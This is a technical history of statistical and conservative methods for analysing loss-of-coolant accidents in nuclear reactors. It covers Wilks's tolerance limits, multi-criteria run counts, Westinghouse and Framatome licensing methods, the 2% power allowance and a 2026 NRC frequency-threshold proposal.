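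For a single criterion, the sign test and Wilks's method always give the same result, because the largest of 59 temperatures is below 1204 °C if and only if all 59 runs pass. With no failures, the equation reduces to Wilks's formula, pᴺ = 0.05. The sign test also allows one failure in 93 runs and two in 124.

The sign test therefore does not fix the weaknesses that Pál and Makai found. It has the same chance of missing a rare violation, and an owner can still rerun it until it passes. It looks more repeatable mainly because it gives less information. Two samples with maxima of 980 °C and 1085 °C both count as 59 passes out of 59, so the report does not show the difference between them.

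Pál and Makai acknowledged another drawback in 2013. The true confidence is often well above the stated 95% and changes erratically with the share of outcomes that pass, because the number of passes has to be a whole number. They called the exact version very conservative.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same number of runs. If the analyst initially treats every possible pass rate as equally likely, then after N passes and no failures the probability that the rate exceeds 95% is 1 − 0.95ᴺ⁺¹, which reaches 95% after 58 runs. This figure is a probability about this particular plant and depends on the starting assumption, whereas Wilks's 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many analyses.

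### Several criteria at once: 59 runs or 124?

The sign test has an advantage when a plant must meet several criteria. A loss-of-coolant analysis produces a peak temperature, a maximum oxidation and a total amount of hydrogen, each with its own limit. Glaeser calls the international argument over how many runs multiple criteria require very controversial.

Guba, Makai and Pál held that three outputs require 124 runs. Their reasoning rests on a theorem in Pál and Makai's 2002 paper, which sets the three limits in sequence. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first limit and sets aside the run that produced it. The analyst then takes the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the second limit, sets that run aside too, and takes the highest hydrogen value among the rest as the third. Because the procedure uses one run for each output, the three limits together cover as many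 outcomes as the third largest value of a single output would, and so require the same number of runs, 124. For two outputs the number is 93.

The theorem holds however the outputs are related. Fifty-nine runs are not enough for this purpose. Suppose the three outputs are independent and an analyst reports the largest value of each from 59 runs. Each value is a valid 95/95 limit on its own, but an outcome can exceed the temperature limit without exceeding the other two, so more outcomes exceed at least one limit than exceed any particular one. The confidence that 95% of outcomes stay below all three limits is only 58%. It would be 95% if the outputs always rose and fell together. Real accidents lie in between, because hotter cladding generally oxidizes more and releases more hydrogen.

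Pál and Makai showed that checking outputs separately can overstate how often a system meets all its limits. They drew 100 pairs of values for two weakly related outputs, and four pairs broke at least one limit. This implies, with 95% confidence, that both outputs meet their limits in at least 91.1% of cases. Analyzing the outputs separately gave 93.8% for each. They also criticized the 1990 GRS report for giving run numbers for several outputs that are correct only if the outputs are independent.

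W. T. Nutt and G. B. Wallis argued that 59 runs are enough, however many criteria there are. They counted a run as a pass only if it met every criterion, so each run has a single pass-or-fail result. If all 59 runs pass, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all the criteria.

Glaeser reports that Krzykacz-Hausmann of GRS reached the same conclusion and proposed a confidence limit for the probability of meeting all the criteria. Glaeser also lists three objections to the sequential method: its limits depend on which output the analyst takes first, it needs many more runs, and it is usually unnecessary because analysts can combine several outputs into one.

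One way to combine them is to divide each result by its limit and keep the largest ratio as the run's score. A run with a peak temperature of 1083 °C, 6.8% oxidation and 0.3% of the possible hydrogen has ratios of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, so its score is 0.90. If the largest score in 59 runs is below 1, the plant passes. That score is also a 95/95 upper bound, so the owner can use it to state how close the plant comes to the nearest limit.

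With 59 runs, an analyst can check whether the plant meets a given set of criteria, which is enough for a regulator who only has to approve or refuse. With 124, the analyst can state three values that 95% of outcomes stay below at the same time, without referring to any criterion. An engineer needs these values to use the calculated oxidation and temperature for some other purpose. Commercial methods came to use both run counts.

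The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the papers. When Pál and Makai apply their sign test to several outputs, they also count a run as a success only if it meets every limit. With no failures, that test needs 59 runs, as Nutt and Wallis said.

### Newer methods

Wilks's method uses only the rank of one result and ignores most of the information in the others. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, try to use the whole sample without assuming a shape for the distribution. They give each candidate for the 95th percentile a penalty, adding 0.95 for every degree a result lies above it and 0.05 for every degree a result lies below it. The total penalty is lowest at the sample's own 95th percentile. They turn these penalties into a probability distribution for the true percentile and take a high value from it as the tolerance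 limit.

The method's one adjustable number controls the width of that distribution. To set it, the computer repeatedly draws new samples from the original data, checks how often the resulting limit is high enough, and adjusts the number until that success rate matches the required confidence.

Pourmohamad and colleagues compared their limits with Wilks's in 1,000 simulated samples from each of four distributions, at 90% confidence. For 95% coverage they used 45 values per sample, the minimum for Wilks's method at that confidence. With a normal distribution, their average limit was 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.21 for Wilks's. With a very long-tailed distribution, the averages were 7.2 and 12.9. For both methods, the limit covered at least 95% of the distribution in close to 90% of the samples. The new method also kept its success rate in samples too small for Wilks's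 formula.

The shorter limits come with a weaker guarantee. Wilks's result is exact for any continuous distribution and any sample size, but Pourmohamad and colleagues prove theirs only for very large samples and rely on simulations for small ones. The difference could matter for a reactor code whose results jump in rare cases. If none of the runs lands beyond the jump, resampling the same data cannot reveal it. Their examples with real data come from ecology, drug manufacturing and environmental monitoring, so no reactor regulator has reviewed the method yet.

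Order statistics describe the outcomes that the code would produce. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems*, question the more basic assumption that these can be treated as the outcomes of the real reactor. They separate the true variation in the plant from the errors of the code and its inputs, and use extreme-value statistics to derive tolerance limits for the plant itself. In problems based on operating data from real reactors, they found substantially larger margins than existing methods gave. No such data exist for a large pipe break, so an analyst would have to estimate the code's error from experiments.

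## 1996–2017: plants license with realistic methods and use the margin

Owners were slow to adopt realistic methods. More than eleven years after the rule change, Travers (2000), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, told the NRC's commissioners that analyses for most licensed reactors still followed Appendix K. By then Westinghouse had a realistic method for large breaks, and its competitor Framatome soon had one too. Both methods kept some pessimistic assumptions but gave owners margin they could use.

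### Westinghouse's first method

Fineman, Atwood and colleagues reviewed the first method for the NRC in *Westinghouse Code Qualification Document for Best Estimate Loss of Coolant Accident Analysis* (1996) and recommended approval with restrictions. The method covered Westinghouse plants with three or four cooling circuits and used WCOBRA/TRAC, the company's version of an NRC code.

The method followed CSAU closely and used the same kind of fitted response surfaces. In one set of runs, analysts varied the break flow, the resistance where the broken pipe joins the vessel, and the rate at which steam condenses. In others, they varied the distribution of power in the core and the plant's starting conditions. A smaller program called HOTSPOT varied the properties of the hottest rod, such as how well the fuel conducts heat and the temperature at which the cladding bursts. Analysts then added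 up the separate effects and corrected the sum using runs of the full code with several inputs changed at once.

Westinghouse left two known errors in its code uncorrected because they made the result too high. In simulations of full-scale German tests, the code predicted that too much emergency water would escape through the break and that too much water would be carried upward out of the core, which worsens steam binding. Westinghouse estimated how much it could lower its results to correct for these errors but did not lower them, although the CSAU group had made such a correction for its own code's error in predicting the escaping water.

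The review focused more on evidence than on statistics. Westinghouse had changed the code's reflood model during development, so it had to recalculate every reflood test that contributed to the uncertainty estimate. The documentation also had problems, and in September 1995 the company gave the NRC a plan to fix them.

### ASTRUM: 124 complete calculations

In 2004 ASTRUM replaced the fitted surfaces with 124 random runs of WCOBRA/TRAC itself, each from the break to the end of the accident. Analysts use these runs to obtain 95/95 limits for peak cladding temperature, maximum oxidation and total hydrogen. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) approved the method for plants designed by Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering.

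The break is also sampled. The computer chooses a complete break or a split in the side of the pipe, with equal probability. A complete break always has the full area of the pipe. A split can have any area from 1 square foot (0.09 m²) to twice the pipe's cross-section, with every value equally likely. The computer then draws a multiplier for the flow from a distribution based on the Marviken tests, which measured discharge at full scale.

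Other conditions stay pessimistic in all 124 runs. Analysts assume a single equipment failure. They first test whether losing outside power makes the accident worse, and use the worse case throughout. The NRC also judged that the method treats the fuel's age at the time of the accident conservatively.

The NRC considered 95% high enough because the analysis already assumes a large break and a failed component. It argued that beyond this level, uncertainty in the calculation is no longer the main factor in the reliability of emergency cooling. On that view, making a pump more reliable would improve safety more than raising the standard to the 99th percentile.

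The evaluation is less convincing on corrections for known errors. The NRC accepted that ASTRUM does not need the separate corrections CSAU used, because each calculation runs continuously from start to finish. This removes the errors that come from adding up separate effects, but CSAU also corrected for faults in the code, and such a fault affects all 124 runs. WCOBRA/TRAC's two known errors in the full-scale tests happened to be conservative.

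The evaluation does not mention the random seed, the number that determines which values the computer draws, so nothing in it specifically prevents an owner from repeating the 124 runs with new seeds until the result improves.

### Which break sizes count?

Westinghouse next extended ASTRUM to small and intermediate breaks in a method called FULL SPECTRUM LOCA. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined it in *Topical Report WCAP-16996-P, Volumes I, II and III, Revision 1* (2016) and found that the method treats break size in two different ways.

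For small breaks, analysts first search for the worst break size, using pessimistic values for the other inputs. They then fix that size and sample a limited set of inputs, keeping the rest pessimistic. They search for the size because random sampling could miss it. In some plants, a change of only 0.005 square feet (about 5 cm²) can alter the peak temperature by 100 °F (56 °C). If the worst temperatures occurred only in a band of sizes that wide, 124 sizes chosen at random between zero and 1 square foot would all miss it 54% of the time.

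For larger breaks, the method samples break size together with all the other uncertain parameters, as ASTRUM does. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that less severe breaks dilute the statistics and that the confidence level for the worst breaks is therefore not well defined.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that only a quarter of the sampled breaks are severe and the rest never come near the limit. The plant can meet the 95% standard even if 20% of the severe breaks exceed the limit, because those failures are only 5% of all breaks. The highest temperature from 124 runs covers 95% of the severe breaks with about 79% confidence. If all 124 runs had used severe breaks, the confidence would be 99.8%.

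The 95% also depends on the convention that half of all large breaks are splits and that every split size is equally likely. Nobody has shown either to be true. If analysts widened the range to include additional harmless breaks, the calculated percentile would fall, but the plant would be no safer.

The committee would have preferred to fix the worst break size first for large breaks too, but it accepted that this was impractical because the worst size depends on the other inputs, which leaves a range of potentially limiting sizes. The committee supported approval partly because the NRC had already accepted ASTRUM and partly because the regulatory guide does not specify a confidence level. Both reasons concern consistency with precedent and guidance, and neither addresses the objection about dilution.

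The committee was also concerned that the draft approval did not list all the procedures and inputs that Westinghouse and the staff had agreed on. Without a complete list, later reviewers could not easily check whether a plant had followed them. The NRC issued its *Final Safety Evaluation for Westinghouse Electric Company Topical WCAP-16996-P/WCAP-16996-NP* (2016) that October and a revised evaluation in September 2017. According to a February 2024 Westinghouse report in NRC files, the method has since been adopted for dozens of operating reactors. In February 2025, Westinghouse (2025) asked to extend it to plants with two cooling circuits.

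### Framatome's method

In August 2001, Framatome asked the NRC to approve its realistic large-break method, which it planned to use first at the H. B. Robinson plant. The approved version, Framatome ANP's *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003), includes some of the correspondence with the NRC.

One letter concerns the temperature below which water can rewet hot cladding. Framatome had based its model on tests at 2.76 times atmospheric pressure. Its first draft described a penalty in case pressure in the plant fell lower, which would make rewetting harder. In March 2002 the company deleted that passage, explaining that the penalty was unnecessary. The tests had used stainless steel, and comparison with data for zirconium alloy suggested that the model's rewetting temperature was already about 200 °F (111 °C) too low.

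Framatome relied on one pessimistic assumption to cover a possible error, as the NRC had done with the Dougall-Rohsenow formula. Framatome's case was stronger than the NRC's because both effects concerned the same quantity and the company had measured the surplus. But the 200 °F applies to rewetting, and the effect on the peak cladding temperature could be much smaller.

The NRC's first questions, in June 2002, were mostly about whether the program matched its manual. The reviewers had compared individual lines of code with the published formulas. In one place, the program multiplied a channel's diameter by 100 where the manual did not. In another, it appeared to apply a formula for the onset of film boiling at flows below the range given in the manual. The reviewers also asked Framatome to list every heat-transfer formula used over the course of a typical calculation and to show that each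 was valid under the conditions when it was applied.

A rewritten version, AREVA's *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2013), identifies which of the important processes analysts treat statistically. AREVA, as the company was then called, assessed uncertainties in the break flow, film boiling, condensation, rewetting, the reaction with steam and containment pressure, among others. The NRC completed its evaluation of this version in June 2016.

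### The 2% allowance

Owners who stayed with Appendix K also wanted to use some of its margin. In 1998 the owner of Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, asked for an exemption from the requirement to assume 102% power because it could measure power with an error of less than 2%.

Operators determine reactor power mainly from the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam,

P ≈ ṁ(h_out − h_in),

where ṁ is the flow of feedwater into the steam generators and the h terms are its energy per kilogram on leaving and entering. A 1% error in the flow therefore causes an error of about 1% in the power. Most plants inferred the flow from the drop in pressure across a narrowed section of pipe. Comanche Peak used a meter made by Caldon, which times pulses of sound traveling through the water.

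In *Proposed Revision of Appendix K to Title 10 Part 50*, Callan (1998) reported that the meter would reduce the uncertainty in power to about 1% or less. The plant could then produce about 1% more power without a new cooling analysis. Six other owners attended the meeting where the plant's owner presented the plan, and the staff expected similar requests from them. The staff proposed changing the rule instead of granting exemptions one at a time. Comanche Peak Unit 2 received permission for a 1% power increase in September 1999.

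Before it could change the rule, the NRC had to find out what the 2% was for. It published its findings with the final rule in the Federal Register on 1 June 2000. The staff's 1973 proposal had described the 2% as an allowance for instrument error, but the adopted text said "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that there were others. The NRC could not establish when or why the wording had changed, and none of the three hearing documents it examined explained why the figure was 2%.

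The agency concluded that the 2% allowance covered only uncertainty in measuring power. No commenter identified another purpose, but all six (four utilities, Caldon and an industry body) supported the change. The conclusion is plausible because the 1973 staff statement links the 2% to measurement, though nobody could rule out that the AEC had also meant it to cover something else.

The amended rule lets owners assume any power from 100% to 102% if they can justify the instrument error. The NRC estimated that a 1% change in power alters the peak cladding temperature by about 15 °F (8 °C), so the full 2% allowance alters it by about 30 °F (17 °C). The NRC accepted the amendment partly because this effect was small compared with the other conservatisms in Appendix K.

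In *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended approving the change. It considered the reduction in conservatism appropriate because the underlying uncertainty had decreased. But it wanted the NRC to define what an uncertainty of "x%" meant, including the confidence level and how to combine several errors. For example, errors of 0.8% from flow and 0.6% from temperature combine to √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0% if they are independent, but to 1.4% if they have the same cause.

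### The same calculated temperature at a higher power

The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (1999) includes a worked example submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body. In the example, a plant is licensed to produce 3,411 megawatts of heat and is analyzed at 3,479 megawatts. If the owner discovers that the instruments can be wrong by 3%, the plant has to reduce its power to 3,378 megawatts. The table applies the same arithmetic to a plant whose owner buys a better meter.

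| | Old meter | Better meter |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for instrument error | 2% | 1% |
| Licensed power | 3,411 MW | 3,445 MW |
| Power assumed in the analysis | 3,479 MW | 3,479 MW |
| Calculated peak cladding temperature | No change | No change |
| Expected peak in a real accident | T | About T + 15 °F (8 °C) |

The calculated result stays as far from 2200 °F as before, but the expected outcome moves about 15 °F closer to real failure.

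NEI argued that this trade is neutral for safety as long as the reactor is no more likely to exceed the power assumed in the analysis. The table meets that condition if the stated errors are two standard deviations of a normal distribution, because actual power then exceeds 3,479 megawatts 2.3% of the time with either meter. The NRC replied that an equal or lower chance of exceeding an analysis limit does not make a plant safer if its power also rises. It expected the overall safety margin to fall, though probably only slightly.

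The two-standard-deviation calculation also assumes that the instrument is working. Caldon searched the incident reports since 1982 and found only a few cases of power above 102%, all caused by unnoticed instrument failures. A more accurate meter helps prevent such cases only if operators can tell when it has failed. Caldon therefore proposed requiring continuous checks and a long record of field use, which its own product was well placed to meet.

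The NRC refused a further request from NEI to let owners with instrument errors above 2% offset them against other conservatisms in Appendix K. The agency said that owners who wanted to adjust individual assumptions should develop a best-estimate method. The refusal kept reviews simple, but the NRC had cited those other conservatisms as a reason for relaxing the 2% requirement.

### How much margin there was, and where it went

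The NRC's figure of 15 °F per percent of power allows a rough comparison of margins in the calculation with power increases. The System 80 study comes closest to a paired result, although its realistic case uses a milder accident.

| Margin or change | Temperature | Equivalent power |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for instrument error cut from 2% to 1% | 15 °F (8 °C) | 1% |
| Comanche Peak power increase, 2008 | About 67 °F (37 °C) | 4.5% |
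| Largest increase the NRC expected in 1988 | 75 °F (42 °C) | 5% |
| CSAU demonstration: 95th percentile to 2200 °F | 628 °F (349 °C) | 42% |
| System 80, Appendix K: result to 2200 °F | About 0 °F | 0% |
| System 80, realistic: result to 2200 °F | 980 °F (544 °C) | 65% |

No plant could raise its power by 42% or 65%. The 15 °F figure is valid only for small changes, and the turbines, pumps and other safety limits would limit the increase to much less than that. After a realistic analysis, large-break cooling may therefore no longer be the limiting factor for a power increase, or uprate, even though most of the calculated margin stays unused.

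*Containment SERs*, an index of NRC approvals, lists a power increase at Comanche Peak from 3,458 to 3,612 megawatts in June 2008. This 4.5% increase raises decay heat by the same percentage, whatever method the owner uses to analyze it. Smaller increases based on better measurement also continued, and NRC approved one in Pennsylvania in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2017).

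Owners could also use the margin without raising total power. The NRC mentioned allowing more power in the hottest fuel and requiring less flow from the emergency pumps. Higher local power gives an owner more freedom in arranging the fuel, but it stores more heat in the rods that are already hottest. A lower flow requirement lets a plant keep running with a weaker pump. In both cases the expected accident temperature rises, as it does with an uprate.

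Switching methods does not change the physical margin, but the owner's later changes reduce it, as in the earlier invented example of a 10% power increase. Even after those changes, the new calculated temperature can be lower than the old one, so comparing the two shows little about whether the plant became safer. Some early realistic results were also too low because the models overestimated how well used fuel conducts heat.

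### Does unused margin have a cost?

Supporters of realistic methods argue that excessive margin can reduce safety. Pessimistic calculations can make it harder to protect the vessel wall from neutrons and can keep engineers from seeing useful changes to the plant. In its 2016 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the example of the pressure at which the emergency tanks start to empty. In a small break, the core can be partly uncovered for an hour before the pressure falls that far. A more realistic calculation could help engineers choose a better setting, which would lower the real temperature as well as the calculated one.

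The New York Power Authority listed other uses in its comments on the 2000 rule. Lower assumed power could make some plant modifications unnecessary or let plants replace equipment later. It could also relax limits on the temperature of the river or lake water that cools a plant. Some plants approached those limits in hot summers. These changes mainly save money, although money saved on an unnecessary modification could pay for a more useful one.

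The argument is sound for the vessel wall and the emergency tanks, but it depends on how the owner uses the margin. The rules do not require the owner to use any of it for safety. An owner who uses it all to raise power gets none of these benefits and has more decay heat to remove after an accident.

Using margin in one place can also make another limit matter more. Frepoli and Ohkawa write in *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* that more demanding fuel cycles and the use of margins had drawn more attention to small and intermediate breaks. Westinghouse developed FULL SPECTRUM LOCA in response, and its *FULL SPECTRUM™ LOCA Methodology* advertises the model as the first to eliminate small breaks as a design constraint. The demand for margin has continued. Idaho National Laboratory's *RISA Fuel Reload Process* (2024) reports that US utilities' most frequent requests include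 better-optimized thermal limits for each new load of fuel, which would reduce fuel costs.

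## 1983–2026: methods between the fully conservative and the fully realistic

Owners could recover some of the hidden margin while keeping part of Appendix K. A hybrid method became available in 1983, and engineers in several countries later developed others. All of these methods cover some uncertainties with pessimistic assumptions and estimate the rest, but they differ in which uncertainties they estimate.

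### General Electric's hybrid

Appendix K leaves many modeling choices to the analyst, and manufacturers had often made those pessimistically too. In November 1983, the NRC staff told the commissioners in SECY-83-472 that companies could relax these additional assumptions if they justified the change with a statistical analysis of uncertainty. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, companies still had to keep the features Appendix K required, and the staff saw the arrangement as a stopgap until it could change the rule.

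General Electric, which designed the boiling water reactors in US power stations, used this approach with its SAFER code. It calculated each accident first with realistic values throughout and then with the required Appendix K features added. It also estimated an upper bound for the realistic result, at about the 95th percentile. The temperature it reported for licensing was

T_lic = T_real + √[(T_K − T_real)² + Σ δᵢ²],

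where T_real is the realistic result, T_K is the result with the Appendix K features, and each δ is the effect of an uncertain plant condition that Appendix K does not address. This temperature had to be higher than the upper bound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the realistic result is 550 °C, the Appendix K result is 800 °C, and two plant conditions could add 80 °C and 60 °C. The licensing temperature is then 550 + √(250² + 80² + 60²) ≈ 819 °C. If the upper bound is 690 °C, the licensing temperature exceeds it by 129 °C, and the method passes its check.

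The formula treats the deliberate pessimism of Appendix K as another random error. As a result, the two plant conditions add only 19 °C, although together they could raise the temperature by 140 °C. The comparison with the upper bound compensates for this, because it tests whether the final temperature is high enough, regardless of how the company calculated it.

Nobody at the 1972 hearing could say how likely the prescribed assumptions were to cover the real temperature. The comparison also partly answered that question. For a plant that passed, the probability was at least 95%, provided that the realistic code and its estimated errors were right. The NRC at first accepted the method only where the upper bound stayed below 1600 °F (871 °C).

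The hybrid method needed no change in the law, and it let plant owners use margin that no rule had required. But their operating limits still depended on the prescribed assumptions.

### One pipe break, four ways

The IAEA's safety guide SSG-2, revised in 2019, sorts accident analyses into four options. Initial conditions are the plant's properties when the accident starts, such as its power. Boundary conditions are inputs from outside the calculation, such as the temperature of the emergency water.

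| Option | Initial conditions and boundary conditions | Which equipment works | Type of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Pessimistic values | Pessimistic assumption | Pessimistic |
| 2. Combined | Pessimistic values | Pessimistic assumption | Aims for accuracy |
| 3. BEPU | Varied within their uncertainty, with some fixed at their worst values | Pessimistic assumption | Aims for accuracy |
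| 4. Realistic | Expected values | Expected state | Aims for accuracy |

The conservative analysis of a large pipe break in the invented plant follows option 1 and gives 1120 °C. The code overstates the decay heat and discards the bypass water. The analysis also assumes that one emergency pump fails and that the reactor starts at 102% power with its hottest rod at the license limit.

Under option 2, the analyst switches to a code that predicts the decay heat and the bypass as accurately as it can, but keeps the failed pump and the pessimistic starting conditions. The result might fall to 1050 °C. Nobody has estimated the code's errors, so the analyst relies on the pessimistic inputs to outweigh them, as they would if they added 150 °C and the code's prediction was 100 °C too low. The analyst also has to know which input values are pessimistic, which is not always obvious. For example, emergency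 tanks at high pressure start to empty earlier, but more of their water may then be lost through the break.

Option 3 is the BEPU analysis that gave 980 °C. The analyst still assumes that the pump fails, but randomly varies the power, the decay heat and the code's uncertain formulas from run to run.

Under option 4, all the pumps work, every input has its most likely value, and a single run gives perhaps 700 °C. In the guide, "realistic" means a best-estimate analysis without a stated uncertainty. Such a result is useful for events beyond those the plant was designed for, or for training operators, but it shows little about how bad the accident could be.

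The four results for the same plant and break span 420 °C. Part of that range arises because the pump works only under option 4, so that option models a different accident.

### The French penalized case

The French utility EDF and the manufacturer Framatome developed a method that uses statistics to choose a single pessimistic calculation. They called it the deterministic realistic method and first applied it in 1997, to a large break in a plant with three cooling circuits.

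Analysts randomly vary the uncertain inputs to the French best-estimate code CATHARE, much as in the GRS method, to find a high percentile of the peak cladding temperature. They then set a few influential quantities to unfavorable values, or penalties, until one run gives a temperature at least as high as that percentile, and they use that run as the licensing calculation.

For the invented plant, the statistical result is 980 °C. An analyst might worsen the cooling during reflood and raise the heat stored in the fuel until a single run gives 1000 °C. The analyst uses sampling to account for uncertainty in the physical models when setting up the method, and relies on these penalties afterward. The failed pump is handled with a bounding assumption, as in BEPU.

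The advantage is that two analysts who run the penalized case get the same temperature, whereas the results of two sets of 59 random runs can differ by 100 °C. An owner cannot improve the result by trying another random seed. An engineer can also trace the effect of a plant change through one calculation.

But the penalized case bounds the statistical result only for the plants and conditions that analysts have checked. Suppose a power increase raises the 95/95 value from 980 °C to 1100 °C but raises the penalized case only from 1000 °C to 1090 °C, because a different process now matters most. The single penalized run is then 10 °C too low, and analysts cannot tell this from its output. A case chosen to bound the temperature may also fail to bound the oxidation, which depends on how long the cladding stays hot. Analysts therefore have to repeat the statistical comparison after any large change,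 so the method saves less effort.

### Atucha II

Argentina's Atucha II is a heavy-water reactor designed in the 1980s. In *The BEPU Challenge in Current Licensing of Nuclear Reactors*, D'Auria, Petruzzi and colleagues (2010) describe how a team of more than thirty scientists worked for over two years on the accident chapter of the reactor's safety report. The team used realistic methods for all 83 events in the chapter, not only for large pipe breaks.

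The team set the plant's starting conditions to their normal values. It then simulated each accident with every system working, including the ordinary control systems that many safety analyses leave out. It used this run to identify which system failure would do the most harm, and repeated the calculation with that failure. The assumed failure therefore bounds the equipment uncertainty, but the team chose it after seeing how the particular accident developed.

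The team found the code's uncertainty with a method from the University of Pisa, which starts from the code's errors in past experiments, instead of the rival method of sampling inputs. The Pisa method divides possible states of the plant into cells according to the time since the accident began and six quantities, such as pressure, remaining water and core power. For each cell, a database holds the code's error in relevant tests, extrapolated to the size of a power station. As the plant calculation passes through the cells, the computer looks up the matching errors.

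Each point on the calculated curve has an error in both value and time. If the code calculates a cladding temperature of 900 °C at 60 seconds, and the stored errors are 80 °C and 5 seconds, the real temperature could be anywhere from 820 °C to 980 °C at some moment between 55 and 65 seconds.

Because these errors come from measurements, they can include the effect of physics that the code lacks, provided the missing process occurred in the tests. Applying them to a full-size reactor relies on the strong assumption that the code's accuracy does not change as the dimensions grow, and D'Auria and colleagues require evidence for this from rigs of different sizes. The assumption can fail, as it did when TRAC's error in predicting bypass changed sign between small rigs and full size. Most large rigs also model ordinary light-water reactors, so applying their results to Atucha II requires a larger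 extrapolation.

The most contentious choice was how to treat the largest break. The analysts used a break with 10% of the pipe's area to meet the traditional requirements. They classed the complete break as beyond the design basis, along with other events less frequent than once in 100,000 years. D'Auria and colleagues explain that a conservative analysis might not have been enough to guarantee margins for the complete break, and that best-estimate methods are acceptable for these less frequent events.

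The team did analyze a complete break, and the plant may well be safe in one. But the classification exempted the event from the stricter test, which the plant might have failed, so the evidence that a complete break is rare matters as much as the cooling calculation. D'Auria and colleagues report wide safety margins overall, but several of them had developed the method, and they wrote before the results went to the Argentine regulator. The regulator had endorsed the general approach in advance.

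### Sampling the equipment as well

All the methods described so far assume that some piece of equipment fails. Extended BEPU replaces that assumption with probabilities. In each run, the computer draws values for the physical inputs and uses failure rates from the plant's risk assessment to draw which pumps, valves and generators work. The first edition of SSG-2 (2009) included an option of this kind, and researchers at the Polytechnic University of Valencia set out a procedure for it in 2017.

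If equipment state i has probability pᵢ, and a share qᵢ of accidents in that state exceed the criterion, the total share that exceed it is

P = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

Suppose that all the emergency pumps work in 98% of accidents, one fails in 1.9%, and several fail in 0.1%. No accidents exceed the limit when all the pumps work, 20% do when one fails, and all do when several fail. The share of accidents that exceed the limit is then 0.019 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0048, or about 0.5%, well below the 5% that the 95% standard allows. A conventional BEPU analysis assumes one failed pump from the start, so 20% of its results exceed the limit and the plant does not meet the standard.

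Extended BEPU gives a more realistic picture of the risk and shows how much a more reliable pump would help. It can also include combinations of failures that the single-failure rule ignores. But the 95% standard becomes far too weak if nothing else changes. In the example, every accident with any failed pump could exceed the limit and the total would still be only 2%, so the plant would pass with no working backup. A regulator who accepted the method would have to raise the required percentage or keep a separate requirement for spare equipment.

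Random sampling also tends to miss important equipment failures. With these probabilities, there is a 30% chance that all the pumps work in all 59 runs, since 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30. The analyst would then learn nothing about what happens when a pump fails. Harmless runs dilute the dangerous ones, as small breaks did in the FULL SPECTRUM method. Analysts can avoid this by making a separate set of runs for each equipment state and weighting the results, but this takes many more runs.

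The answer also depends on the failure probabilities. If each pump fails independently once in 100 demands, two particular pumps fail together once in 10,000. But they could fail together much more often if the same maintenance error can disable both.

### The 2026 proposal: frequency decides the method

In the United States, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to adopt numerical thresholds to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC (2026) announced a proposal in response on 1 July 2026, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package, which also covers new fuel and the credibility of computer models. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

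One measure would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the main reactor rules. US rules use the first term to decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls, but the general definitions in those rules do not explain it. A draft guide, DG-1454, supplies the numbers. Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to Nieh, describes the scheme:

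| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor per year | Class | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis | Traditional conservative methods |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis | Best-estimate methods, with an evaluation of key uncertainties |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

In the middle class, analysts may also count on ordinary equipment that the event leaves undamaged, but they must justify the remaining margin and look for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event would have much worse consequences. The middle class therefore falls somewhere between the IAEA's third and fourth options.

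The NRC would not use the new classes to drop requirements for specific events, such as a loss of all alternating-current power. The largest pipe break would also still need an analysis, because section 50.46 explicitly includes it. That section has its own option for realistic analysis, which presumably remains available even though the guide assigns conservative methods to design basis events.

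The guide compares the thresholds with the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's frequency, so poor data push an event into a stricter class. If an event has never happened in N reactor-years, that bound is about 3/N. It takes 30,000 reactor-years without an event to show that the frequency is below 10⁻⁴, and 3 million to show that it is below 10⁻⁶. The world's power reactors have accumulated only about 20,000. Operating records alone cannot put an event in the lower-frequency classes, so analysts also have to rely on models of how equipment fails and on expert judgment.

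With a sharp threshold, a small change in these estimates can change whether a plant passes. After its 10% power increase, the invented plant has a conservative result of 1240 °C, which fails, and a BEPU result of 1100 °C, which passes. If the same rule applied to its accident, the plant would fail if the accident's estimated frequency were 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and pass if it were 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in most such estimates.

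How analysts group events also affects their class. An event with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ belongs in the top class, but if an applicant splits it evenly into four, each new event falls below the threshold. The NRC says the guide would describe acceptable ways to group events, so reviewers will need to watch how applicants use them.

The NRC based the thresholds on initiating events, such as a pipe break, because a threshold for whole sequences would usually require a full risk assessment. An existing method for advanced reactors, the Licensing Modernization Project, uses sequences instead. If a pipe breaks with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a pump then fails once in 100 times, the sequence has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶. DG-1454 would put the break in the top class regardless of how rarely the pump fails. This keeps some of the protection that extended BEPU removes.

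### The advisory committee's comments

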